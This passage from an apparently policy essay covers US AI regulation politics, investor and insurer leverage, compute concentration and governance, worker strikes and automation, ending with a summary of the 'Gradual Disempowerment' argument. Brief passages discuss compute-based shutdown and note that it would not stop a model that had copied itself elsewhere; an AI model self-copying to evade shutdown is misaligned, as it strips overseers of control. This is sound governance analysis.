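States reply that they can test and correct rules faster than Congress. Fiefia said at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI", though he accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Butler proposes that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Courts could then apply the ordinary rule that federal law prevails where a company cannot obey both federal and state law. This would give companies much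 of the uniformity they want, because states have less reason to write their own laws when the federal one is good. It would not satisfy a company that wants weaker rules than California's.

### What the new Congress can pass

From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If they stay united, they can pass a safety bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate they need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and then they need Trump's signature. Overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would mean winning over 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone votes.

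Democrats can get around the 60-vote rule with a budget bill, as Republicans tried to do in 2025, but a budget bill can't include most safety duties because its provisions must concern spending or taxes. It might make a tax break for data centres conditional on audits, though Trump could veto that too.

The Democrats' House majority is more useful for stopping pre-emption. A federal ceiling on state rules can't pass the House if Democrats unite against it, and another moratorium like the one proposed in 2025 has almost no chance of passing before 2029. Committees can also hold hearings and subpoena companies' records without Republican votes or the president's consent. A subpoena places no lasting safety duty on a developer, but it can uncover evidence that an attorney general or the sponsor of a later bill can use.

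A federal law on frontier AI therefore needs a bargain. Trump has demanded a single federal standard, and pre-emption is the main thing Democrats could offer him in return for enforceable duties. Trahan's floor offers him much less than her original bill did. Jung (2026), writing for a free-market legal foundation, concedes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that pre-emption, too, will require bipartisan compromise.

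Agreement is most likely on disclosure and outside audits. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support them. Duties that no large developer has accepted, such as Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence, have no realistic chance of getting 60 Senate votes while Trump is president.

In September, Obernolte hoped to combine the 11 parts of his package for a floor vote in December, before the new members arrive. Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. At the debate on 1 December, Fiefia and Butler said they did not expect a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Schruers doubted that whatever passed would be comprehensive.

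States will probably act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session, when he will have joined the chamber where it failed.

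## Concentrated capital and dependence on investment

A company can influence a safety bill without paying a lobbyist or backing a candidate. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom observed that private companies in a market economy decide where to build, whom to hire and how much to invest. Officials can't order companies to invest, but they need the investment because a recession reduces tax revenue and may lead to the government's defeat at the next election. An official who expects a rule to frighten investors may therefore weaken it before any company complains.

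Political scientists call this the structural power of business. Instrumental power is influence that companies exert deliberately, for example through lobbying and donations. The two are hard to separate in practice, because an industry that officials fear losing usually has lobbyists too.

Lindblom's theory can't fully explain business influence, since Congress passed the vehicle safety law of 1966 despite opposition from some of the country's largest investors. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in 2002 that structural power varies, and that American business has more of it over a state than over the national government. A company can move a factory from Ohio to Indiana much more easily than it can move one out of the United States.

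Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. The economy depends on AI investment.
2. A few companies control that investment.
3. They could withhold it, or move it, in response to a safety rule.
4. Officials believe they would.

If officials believe a threat, it can work even when the company is bluffing.

### How much the economy depends on AI

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft plan capital expenditure of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This is roughly 2% of US GDP, though some of the money goes to warehouses or data centres abroad. The cash flow figures below come from a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after running its business and paying for its investments.

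| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to official figures in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Economists disagree about how much of this growth came from AI, mainly because they treat imports differently.

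GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians add up everyone's spending, including spending on imported goods, and then subtract imports. If Microsoft buys a Taiwanese server for $100,000, investment and imports both rise by $100,000 and GDP does not change. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported an estimate that imports of AI equipment had taken about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth, and wrongly concluded that AI investment was holding the economy back. The same equipment had added a similar amount to growth when it was counted as investment.

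In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, so the net direct effect was close to zero. His comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, most of which is American work.

The economy may depend more on AI share prices than on AI construction. Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) attributes most of the growth in consumer spending to richer households, whose wealth had risen with the stock market. Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan calculated in September 2025 that AI-related shares had produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. At the end of that year, seven large technology companies made up about a third of the index. A crash in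 AI shares would therefore hurt businesses unrelated to AI, such as shops and restaurants.

Other investment would probably replace some of the lost AI investment. In The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, the economist Dean Baker notes that businesses in some areas can't find construction workers and that construction other than data centres has fallen since early 2025. If AI companies built less, some data-centre construction workers could build other things. But this would take time, and a politician facing an election next year will worry more about the crash.

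State and local governments depend on AI in different ways. California gets most of its general revenue from personal income tax, and the top 1% of earners typically pay 40% or more of that tax, much of it on income from shares. When the dot-com boom ended, the state's revenue from capital gains and stock options fell by about two-thirds in two years. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, local budgets are more exposed. A 2024 study by the legislature's audit commission found that in five localities with established data centres, the centres supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue.

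### Whether the companies could stop investing

Four companies make most of the investment, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, planned another $88 billion for 2026, according to Finance.ua. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers most involved in the fights over safety laws, mostly rent their computing power, so they control less of this investment than their prominence suggests, although their demand is one of the main reasons for it.

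A general refusal to invest is not a believable threat, because any company that stopped would fall behind the others. The companies have also made long-term commitments to suppliers. Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion in future purchases at the end of September. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon saying it would spend "meaningfully more in 2027". The four companies' capital expenditure in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier, even though California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for new models were in force. This shows only that mild rules haven't deterred them from investing. A shutdown power might worry investors more.

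Moving an investment is much easier than cancelling it. A company can't relocate an existing data centre, but it can choose where to build the next one.

### What leaving would cost: an invented example

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, and 12% of it, or $2.4 billion, comes from customers in one large state. Serving those customers costs half of that amount, so leaving the state would reduce the developer's profit by $1.2 billion a year. A new state law would require audits and incident reports that cost the developer $30 million a year.

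The developer also plans a $10 billion data centre in the state. The best site across the border would cost $100 million more over the life of the building. Suppose the state makes the same $30 million duty a 15-year condition of the building permit, so that it applies only to a developer that builds there.

| Decision | Cost of accepting the duty | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep selling in the state | $30 million a year | $1.2 billion a year |
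| Whether to build the data centre there | $450 million over 15 years | $100 million |

Leaving the market would cost the developer 40 times as much as obeying the law, so the state can safely ignore a threat to leave. But the developer would save $350 million by building across the border. Even if it discounts future payments at 10% a year, the permit condition costs it about $230 million, more than twice the cost of moving.

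If the law covers every developer that sells in the state, a developer still owes the duty after moving its data centre elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act works this way, since it covers models that a developer deploys or operates in the state, wherever it trained them.

A developer might still move the data centre to punish the state. If this persuaded legislators to repeal the law, the developer would recover the extra $100 million in less than four years. But its rivals would also benefit from the repeal, so each developer would prefer that another paid for the move.

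### Threats over SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

In an August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Senator Scott Wiener replied that this made no sense, because the bill covered companies that did business in the state, wherever they were headquartered. He added that technology companies had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and had stayed.

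Wiener was right about the incentives, but Newsom vetoed the bill. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The AI Now Institute recounts that eight Democratic members of Congress had written to him with worries about "the innovation economy of California". Structural power would explain the veto well, but so would the heavy lobbying against the bill, and both probably mattered.

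The threat to leave came up again in September 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if state officials blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it intended to leave. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the restructuring the next month, Sam Altman wrote that he had told Bonta OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued, and Bonta did sue a year later.

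Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI had already changed its service to keep a market that spring. After Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about a month, then added privacy notices and age checks and returned.

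A company's threat to withhold a single product is more believable than a threat to leave the market, because withholding a product costs it much less. It also lets voters see what they are missing. In 2024 Meta kept its new multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, out of the European Union. It blamed unpredictable regulation, though its main complaint concerned privacy law rather than the AI Act.

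The EU has also softened its plans, even though no major developer has left. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI, and it later postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. AI Now attributes the general shift to electoral shifts to the right, security concerns and pressure from the Trump administration. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes that industry had also warned that compliance costs would drive AI development to less restrictive places. Such a warning may be enough to persuade officials already anxious about slow growth to soften the rules.

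### Officials who want the industry to grow

President Trump's public statements fit Lindblom's theory closely. He has called data centres the "oil of the next 20, 25 years", according to Financial Express' *Trump's 'next oil' boom targeted in new US bill* (2026). When AI shares fell in November 2026, he said he would not allow "robust regulation", and the White House urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* presents these steps as part of an effort to protect the industry from its investors' doubts. Trump had opposed strict AI rules since he returned to office, so the fall in share prices can't be the main reason for these steps, although the timing suggests a link.

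California's behaviour is harder to explain with the theory. Its budget depends heavily on technology fortunes, yet that same month its officials responded to the hacking incidents by proposing a shutdown power.

### Competition with China

The argument from competition with China holds that if American rules slow American developers, Chinese developers will reach the most powerful systems first, and the United States will be less safe. This argument doesn't require any company to threaten to leave. AI Now describes how Trump has presented regulation as a sure way to lose the race with China. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

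The strength of this argument depends on how much a rule slows developers. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers lead by eight months. A six-month pause that China ignored would use up three-quarters of that lead. A safety test that delayed a release by two weeks would use about 6% of it, and a yearly audit that ran alongside ordinary work might use none. The argument is therefore a serious objection to a unilateral pause but a weak one to the disclosure duties and audits in current state laws.

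Some safety duties would help the United States keep its lead. A Chinese laboratory that stole an American model's weights would avoid the cost of training the model, so requiring developers to protect their weights also serves national security. China also regulates its own developers. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for many public chatbots, but these mainly concern political content and aren't evidence that China would match American rules on catastrophic risk.

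Members of Congress who accept the China argument still vote for some rules. Representative Gabe Evans, who wants America to "outcompete Communist China", sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on data centres' electricity costs that the House passed by 417 to 3 in September 2026. The bill only requires state utility commissions to consider a standard, so members risked little by supporting it.

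### The government as customer and shareholder

The US government is a very large customer and could use its contracts to demand safety measures. So far it has mostly asked developers for fewer restrictions, as in Google's agreement with the Pentagon. AI Now describes the administration's purchasing memos as a way to speed up government adoption of AI.

Buying AI also makes the government more dependent on its suppliers. An agency that has built its work around a model will be reluctant to support an order to shut it down. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of AI Now argued in 2025 that stable government contracts would protect AI companies if private demand fell (quoted in Common Dreams, *Ocasio-Cortez Says ‘We Should Not Be Entertaining a Bailout’ of AI Industry*).

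Part-ownership would create a more direct conflict. Altman has offered the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI, according to a conservative opinion article, Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026). If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cut its value by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion on paper. Voting shares could also let officials demand safety measures from inside the company, but they would have to accept lower returns.

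### What investors have obtained

The companies also depend on investors. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America expects spending by the largest data-centre companies to reach as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash and needing to borrow the difference.

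A lender can write a safety duty into a loan. The contract could require a developer to pass an outside audit each year, and let the lender demand early repayment if the developer did not pass. This would meet all four tests for a binding duty. Banks already attach environmental conditions to many loans for dams and mines. But buyers of ordinary corporate bonds usually ask for far fewer promises, and a lender to a data centre cares mainly about whether the tenant will pay the rent.

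Investors' recent complaints have been about money. Finance.ua reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft lost almost $900 billion in combined market value after their third-quarter results because shareholders disliked the rising costs and shrinking cash flow. This pressure might slow construction, but it could also push a company to release products sooner. SoftBank attached a deadline and an expensive penalty to its investment in OpenAI, but used them to press for the restructuring that safety campaigners opposed.

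Some shareholders have asked for more disclosure about AI. In 2024 the AFL-CIO proposed that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines, and the proposal received 37.5% of the vote. Such proposals are normally advisory, so Apple could have ignored even a majority vote, though boards prefer not to ignore majorities.

Founders can prevent such a majority. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 61% of its votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. If every other shareholder backed a safety proposal, it would get 39% of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic used a different device, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. The trust also limits investors' power, but its purpose is to protect the company's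 mission from them.

### Listing on the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and lost more than 20% of their value within a day or so, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*. Listing subjected the company to legal duties that largely don't apply to private developers. It must regularly publish its accounts and the main risks to its business. If it misleads investors about something important, the Securities and Exchange Commission can fine it and shareholders can sue for their losses.

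Pension funds, including those that unions help to run, can sue a listed developer over false safety claims, a right that the state frontier laws give only to attorneys general. If a developer claimed to test every model for dangerous abilities but had skipped the tests, and its shares fell when the truth came out, a pension fund that had bought the shares could sue. However, the developer's duty is only to be honest with investors, and it can meet that duty by warning them plainly that its models may cause a disaster.

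Delaware law gives shareholders another route, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Once such a company is listed, shareholders who together own $2 million of its shares can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against its public purpose. They would rarely win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

### Insurers

Insurers have sometimes made industries safer. From the 1860s the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, because every explosion cost it money. An AI insurer could likewise demand audits and charge careless developers more.

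In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A month earlier it had reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the amount was much lower. The state laws count property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, so even $300 million would cover less than a third of the damage from the smallest such disaster.

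A developer can also go without insurance if it dislikes the terms. Legislators could remove that choice by making insurance compulsory, as Congress did for nuclear power plants in 1957. They would still have to decide who pays for losses too large for any insurer. The nuclear law handled this by sharing costs across the industry and capping liability.

### The resolution against a bailout

Lenders have less reason to impose conditions if they expect the government to rescue a failing developer. The possibility of a rescue became prominent in November 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly discussing federal loan guarantees for chip factories. Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

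Representatives Maxine Waters and Greg Casar introduced a House resolution against AI bailouts on 29 October 2026, with 11 other Democrats. The draft, quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, compares AI borrowing with the lending that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Under the draft, Congress "must refuse to provide any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies or banks that face collapse because of their exposure to AI, and should instead help the people harmed. The resolution also opposes emergency lending, capital injections and large exit payments for executives, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Senator Schiff planned to introduce a similar measure after Thanksgiving.

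The resolution would state the House's opinion but would not bind anyone, including a later Congress. Casar wants a vote early in 2027 to put members on record. HR NEWS (2026) calls the talk of a bailout "a warning, not a proposal on the table".

The phrase "exceptional regulatory support" could matter more than the refusal of money. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's term "covert" bailout for help such as looser rules or tax relief. They apply it to a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 and to the regulator's decision to exempt some data-centre debt from important requirements. This stretches the term, since a bill that makes power lines easier to build also helps many healthy businesses. But they are right that a government can protect AI companies without paying them.

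A promise to refuse a bailout is also hard to keep once a crisis starts. On 29 September 2008 the House rejected a $700 billion rescue for the banks. The Dow Jones index fell 777 points that day, and four days later the House passed a revised version. Investors had sold shares to protect themselves, but their selling put more effective pressure on the House than any lobbyist could have.

A rescue can, however, give the government unusual power over a company. In 2009 the Obama administration made General Motors replace its chief executive and restructure in return for more aid. Congress could similarly demand outside audits or the power to order a shutdown as a condition of rescuing an AI developer, and the company would have little choice but to accept.

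## Concentrated compute and the automation of work

Much of what technology companies are borrowing pays for chips and data centres, and very few companies make or own the chips that train frontier models. A regulator therefore has only a few firms to watch, but regulators need information from those firms, and outside researchers need their models and computing power. Workers at a chip factory or a laboratory could in theory delay much of the industry by stopping work, though AI is starting to do some of that work.

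### Who makes, owns and rents the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research institute Epoch AI. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million units, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

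Some earlier steps in the supply chain are at least as concentrated. In the table below, the chip design figure comes from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research. The manufacturing figure comes from the market researcher TrendForce, as reported by Focus Taiwan. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies the sole maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* ranks the cloud companies, which rent out computing power.

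| Step | Who dominates it | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands) | The only maker |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | Over 60% of AI computing power |
| Making chips that other companies design | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of the market, April–June 2026 |
| Owning AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71%, end of 2025 |
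| Renting out computing power | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | The three largest cloud companies |
| Supplying electricity | Many local utilities | No dominant company |

Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at more than 90%, but that older figure covers only graphics processors, so it excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC's share includes chips for phones and many other products. Its nearest rival, Samsung, earned $3.26 billion from this business in the same quarter, according to DRAMeXchange, compared with TSMC's $40.2 billion.

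Electricity supply is much less concentrated nationally, but a data centre usually depends on one local utility. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database can together supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing equipment, more than New York City's peak demand. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, accounts for 1.2 gigawatts.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that train frontier models on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main laboratory 1 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6 million, or about 30% of the world total implied by Google's share. Epoch AI expects that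 the leading laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years.

OpenAI rents its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google. These suppliers are rarely neutral, because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic.

### What officials can do with chips

Sastry and colleagues make the best-known case for regulating AI through compute. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, so they are hard to control once they leak. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and look up their rated speed, and whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws as much power as a town. Because so few companies make the chips, officials could track nearly all of them from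 the factory.

The paper also explains why rules on deployment aren't enough. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so officials would struggle to find every copy, particularly if someone had stolen the weights. A model can also do damage inside the company that made it, before any customer has access. Officials have the best chance of noticing a dangerous model during training, when its developer needs an enormous cluster.

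The proposals in the paper would strengthen three abilities of government:

- **Visibility.** Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much computing each customer uses. They could have to check who their largest customers are and report very large jobs. An international registry could record each sale of an advanced chip.
- **Allocation.** Governments could give computing time to safety research or public-interest projects, or slow the overall pace of AI by limiting supply.
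- **Enforcement.** A cloud company could cut off a developer that breaks the law. Chips could also be built so that a large training run starts only when several parties approve it.

A 2023 executive order required companies to report large computing clusters to the US government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. SB 1047, which nearly became law, would have required checks on cloud customers. Chips that need several parties' approval are still a research idea. The paper's authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable.

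When developers rent computers, the main advantage for groups that want to bind them is that a law can also reach the companies supplying the computers. If California gains the power to shut down a model, it could send the order to Microsoft and Oracle as well as to OpenAI, and Microsoft and Oracle could cut off the computers without OpenAI's help. This would not work with Google, Meta or SpaceX, which run their own data centres. It also would not stop a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

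Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring what customers compute could violate their privacy and expose trade secrets, and that a regulator's records would be an obvious target for spies. A bad government might also abuse the power to switch off chips remotely. They therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and using such controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. They also warn that some narrow models, for example in biology, could be dangerous without using much compute.

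### How much outsiders can see

Satellite images can show where data centres are, but not which chips are inside or whether they are training a model or recommending videos. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how an analyst can recognise a data centre from its cooling towers, electrical substation and rows of backup generators. In its two case studies, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, company announcements did not always match what was on the ground. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project, the best public database, covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

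Campaigners can use these methods too, since commercial satellite images start at about $15 per square kilometre. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, took aerial thermal photographs showing 33 gas turbines giving off heat at xAI's data centre in Memphis. The mayor had said that only 15 were in use. Such evidence helps residents enforce an air-pollution permit, but it can't show whether a developer skipped a safety test.

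Chips also go missing on the way to the customer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares trade records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it doesn't prove smuggling. That many chips wouldn't close China's gap with the American companies, but it could be enough to train a model missing from every registry.

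### Cheaper training and the 10^26 threshold

Sastry and colleagues listed progress in algorithms and hardware as a weakness of their approach. Such progress affects a fixed threshold in two opposite ways.

Better hardware makes it easier to cross the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. If each sustained 10^15 operations a second, about half its rated maximum, the site could perform 10^26 operations in 19 hours. As computing power gets cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold, though the revenue test will still exempt small ones from fines.

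As algorithms improve, developers can train models with dangerous abilities using less compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If training a model that gives real help with a biological weapon takes 2 × 10^26 operations today, at that rate an equally capable one would take 2.5 × 10^25 two years later, a quarter of the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 already competed with leading American models, though the rule of thumb for training compute puts it at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the threshold.

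Developers also now get better results by letting a finished model work on a problem for longer, but the state laws' threshold does not count the operations used when customers run a model.

The threshold is therefore still a good way to identify the developers with the most advanced models, because they keep using more compute than everyone else, but it is a much worse way to measure danger. If legislators lowered it each year to keep up with better algorithms, it would eventually cover universities and start-ups they meant to exempt.

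### Researchers and regulators who depend on the companies

Universities used to train many of the largest AI models. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of these models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Over a similar period, the share of new AI PhDs who took industry jobs rose from about 20% to about 70%.

Researchers who stay in academia have little computing power. When Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in 2024, two-thirds rated their access to computing at three out of five or lower, and only one in ten could use an H100. The survey was small, and people who felt short of chips may have been more likely to answer it. But the difference between a few chips and OpenAI's 1.7 million is too large to be a result of sampling.

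Many academics also take the companies' money. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined the CVs of 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at four leading North American universities. They could determine the funding of 83, and 48 of these (58%) had received a grant or fellowship from a large technology company. Even if none of the others had, that would be 36% of all 135. The figures can't show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions, but a researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to choose questions the company won't mind.

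Access to the models themselves may be the most serious constraint on safety research. Companies' terms of service often forbid probing that would uncover dangerous behaviour, and researchers who ignore them can lose their accounts. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking developers to promise legal protection for good-faith safety testing.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make up for part of this. In 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by only about four months on the general measure used in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An academic can therefore study fairly advanced AI without anyone's permission, but she can't learn from an open-weight model whether OpenAI properly isolates the agents it tests.

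Independent work on compute governance also has ties to industry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* has 19 authors, five of whom, including the first, worked at OpenAI. The paper still proposes reporting duties that would fall on OpenAI, which suggests that such ties do not always produce advice convenient for the company. It may also have benefited from contributors who knew how large clusters work.

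Regulators, like the academics, depend largely on developers for information. California learns about most incidents only if the developer reports them. A cloud company's records of compute use could reduce this dependence a little by letting officials check a developer's claim about the size of a training run, but officials would still need the developer or a whistleblower to tell them what the model did.

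### Strikes at the narrow points

The AI supply chain depends on even fewer plants than General Motors did during the Flint strike. TSMC's advanced chip lines are fully booked, so other factories could not easily make up a lost month of production. In principle, a few thousand people in Taiwan could disrupt AI more than any American union could.

Samsung provides a test of this theory, because it is one of three companies that make nearly all the high-speed memory that AI chips need. In July 2024, about 6,500 members of its largest union began the company's first full strike, mainly over pay and leave. The union openly aimed to disrupt production. Samsung said production was not disrupted, and the strikers returned to work within four weeks without a deal.

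Several things weakened the strike. Only about 5% of Samsung's South Korean workforce walked out, and analysts had pointed out that modern chip factories are so automated that they need few people to keep running. Samsung also lagged behind its rival SK Hynix in memory for AI at the time, so AI developers would hardly have noticed a delay. A strike today would cost much more because demand is so high, so the 2024 strike doesn't prove that chip workers are powerless. But it suggests that workers at a narrow point in the supply chain have little leverage if the machines can run without most of them.

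Timing also limits what different workers can do. Chip and construction workers can delay new computing capacity, but the millions of chips already installed will keep running. Power workers could affect existing data centres at once, although many have backup diesel generators and some, like OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, have their own gas turbines.

These workers have so far shown little interest in using this power for AI safety. Samsung's staff wanted better pay, TSMC has long operated without a union, and American electricians want more data centres built. The US ban on secondary boycotts would also stop most American workers in the supply chain from striking over a developer's safety tests.

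### What a stoppage is worth when AI can do the work

Suppose a complete stoppage costs an employer V dollars a day, but AI can take over a share s of the work that strikers leave undone. The employer then loses only

V × (1 − s)

a day. Take the developer from the earlier invented example, which would lose $5 million for each day that its engineers delayed a new model, and $200 million if it accepted a safety rule.

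| Share of the work AI can do (s) | Loss per day | Days until the strike costs as much as the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | 40 |
| 0.5 | $2.5 million | 80 |
| 0.9 | $0.5 million | 400 |

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Engineers able to strike for that long could win if s is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9, and the company would know this before the strike began.

The formula leaves out the possibility that AI also makes the company more profitable, which would help workers. If V rises tenfold to $50 million while s rises to 0.9, a strike costs $5 million a day, the same as before. The formula also assumes that doing 90% of the work produces 90% of the value. If the remaining tenth includes something essential, such as repairing a failed cluster or approving a release, a strike by the few people who do it could still cost the company all of V. Twenty such people could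 organise much more easily than 200, as Olson's theory predicts, but the company could also buy them off more easily.

### How much AI research Claude already leads

Laboratory staff have more reason than most workers to worry about s, because their employers are trying to automate AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If s were 0.26, a strike at the invented developer would cost $3.7 million a day and would have to last 54 days instead of 40 to cost as much as the rule.

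The 0.26 figure is only a rough estimate of s. Anthropic produced it, using its own models to rate the work, and it covers only one company. "Led" also means that Claude led the work under human supervision, and the supervisors might join a strike. The true s could then be far below 0.26, particularly in a long strike, because nobody would be correcting the model's mistakes. It could also be higher, since Claude presumably does a good part of the work that people lead.

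The trend in automation is clearer than its current extent. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. This measures usage, not how many researchers the agents could replace, but such heavy use suggests that the agents help.

Staff who want a safety concession have reason to seek it soon, in a form that doesn't depend on their future leverage. A promise that the company keeps only because engineers might strike will weaken as AI takes over more of their work. If the engineers used the same threat to obtain a contract that an outside body could enforce in court, the company's duty would survive even after AI had taken over most of that work.

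A whistleblower's leverage doesn't depend on s in the same way, but she has to know that something is wrong. If AI agents run most of the tests and write up the results, fewer people will be able to notice.

### Gradual Disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could lose control of their future even if no model seizes power and nobody misuses one. Most accounts of an AI catastrophe involve one of those two events.

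The argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, each company and government has a reason to use it, and those that refuse will fall behind competitors that don't. Institutions then have less reason to care what people want. The effects reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws that might have protected workers. By the time most people object, institutions may no longer need anything that people could refuse to provide.

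Oil states offer a partial precedent. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes, and political scientists have often found them less accountable. But Norway remained a healthy democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. This suggests that rules made while people still have leverage can last after they lose it.

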